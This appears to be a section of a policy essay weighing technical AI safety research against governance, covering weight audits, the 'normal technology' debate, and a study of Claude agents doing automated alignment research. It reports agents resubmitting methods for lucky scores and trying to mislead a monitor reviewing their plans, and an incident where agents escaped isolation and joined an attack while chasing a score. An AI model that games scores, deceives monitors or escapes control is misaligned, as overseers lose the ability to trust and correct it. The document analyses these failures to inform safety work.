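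An auditor can examine a model with less risk of theft if the weights stay on the developer's computers. The auditor sends in a program that examines them and receives only its results. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If no more than ten megabytes of results may leave each day, smuggling out the whole model would take about 270 years. But the developer could substitute a safer model for the one it sells, or study the auditor's program and train the next model to pass. A digital fingerprint can show whether two files are identical, but not which file is answering customers, unless the auditor also trusts the computers that run it.

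Some of this is possible today. Governments can count advanced chips, inspect large data centres, whose power consumption is hard to hide, and make companies keep training logs. Auditors can work on a developer's premises, fingerprint model files and run their own tests. These measures would make cheating harder, but they would not convince a suspicious rival that no secret training run had taken place, or let an auditor examine a model thoroughly without trusting somebody's hardware.

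The need for tools such as methods for checking training logs is a good argument for technical work, though much of that work is different from making models obey. Such a method can be useful even if alignment remains unsolved, but it has no effect unless someone uses it. The fix for predictive policing, for example, was neglected.

### AI as a normal technology

Much of the urgency about alignment comes from the expectation that AI will soon far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects that expectation. It compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how their staff worked. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.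 The argument is about how quickly people put new abilities to use, so rapid progress on tests such as METR's does not refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They argue that because people use tools, AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They expect AI to greatly outperform such people at few important tasks. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, people can control advanced AI with monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs, many of which engineers already use.

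Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the critics of technical safety that it is insufficient. They consider inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power more important risks than a machine takeover, and attribute these risks to people and organisations that use AI for their own ends. But they also say technical research has produced many useful ways to prevent accidents, and that people undervalue it because they judge it by whether it can guarantee a safe superintelligence.

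They disagree with many advocates of governance about regulating models. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who has powerful AI, such as by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, and that falling costs would make enforcement ever more intrusive. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one would spread everywhere. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their source. For biological weapons, that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

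*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, argues that an intervention needs special justification to the extent that it restricts people before harm has been shown, burdens companies for what their customers might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It also argues that restrictions on the leading companies would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind. The essay still supports transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and strict standards for uses such as medicine and transport. It also accepts that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

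The argument for resilience is weakest on who would build it. Resilience takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have done little of this so far. A few months' delay is worth very little unless defenders use it. If governments continue to do little, a decision not to restrict models may leave society without resilience either.

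The Hugging Face attack counts against their argument that risks come mainly from deploying AI, and that a badly behaved system would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. These agents did their damage before release, during a test. On the other hand, the failures included poor isolation and unheeded warnings, which are ordinary problems with ordinary remedies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects both the prediction of slow adoption and the idea that control without alignment is enough. If the paper is right, the remedies that suit today's agents will fail against much more capable ones.

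### Alignment research by machines

If AI can do alignment research itself, technical progress may depend less on how many people work on it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in models, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to reduce one fault in a small open-weight model. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, ran them for about 30 minutes each on a single chip, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

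On all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

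That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise an idea after seeing it fail, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of about three points, the highest-scoring one would appear about eight points better than it was. The price difference is more impressive. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so a full team run costs at most $960 plus the cost of the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200.

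In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score to 65 percent in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent on the same measure, which covers only the ten faults.

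The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but a few tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The monitors caught these attempts and none became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

All ten faults had good tests before the agents began, but nobody had a test for 700 agents joining an attack that none had been asked to make. Some failures may appear only after days of work, so a researcher could not try hundreds of remedies for those failures at 30 minutes each. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

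Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute have a deeper worry, which is that somebody eventually has to decide whether all the evidence shows that a new model is safe, and people are bad at judging this. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If there is a 5 percent chance that they share a mistaken assumption that makes them all miss it, the chance is at least 5 percent. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to overlook. An automated programme could therefore produce a convincing but false assurance of safety without any agent intending to deceive.

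### One more unit of effort

Suppose a future system will be safe only if adequate methods exist and developers use them. If the chance that the methods exist is 30 percent, the chance that developers use them is 60 percent, and the two are independent, the chance of safety is 18 percent. Raising the first chance by ten points increases the chance of safety to 24 percent, while raising the second by ten points increases it only to 21 percent. If the two chances were reversed, improving use would help more. Success in either field makes work in the other more valuable, which is a reason to fund the one that is further behind.

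Governance can be the better use of money if its gains cost less than those from research. Suppose there is a 30% chance that safety methods will exist and a 60% chance that developers will use them if they do. If $1 million could raise the first chance by one percentage point or the second by three, spending it on research would make safety 0.6 points more likely, and spending it on governance would make it 0.9 points more likely. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect. The calculation also omits harm from systems that follow harmful instructions, which mostly calls for governance, and any risk that alignment research itself adds.

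Incidents can provide some of the missing information. The case for more research is stronger if a developer followed the best known practice and its agents still escaped, while ignored warnings or a skipped known precaution strengthen the case for inspectors who can make the developer stop. The Hugging Face attack supports both cases, because OpenAI had no reliable way to keep its models from pursuing a better score at other people's expense and also had weeks to react.

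Cheap automated research is a reason to move people away from faults that already have good tests. Technical researchers could work on faults nobody can yet measure, or check what the automated researchers produce. An extra person helps governance more where very few people do the work. About 15 people work full-time on California's AI safety legislation, so one more would add about 7 percent. But an expert on neural networks may be bad at drafting bills, and would probably do more good by building the tools that auditors lack.
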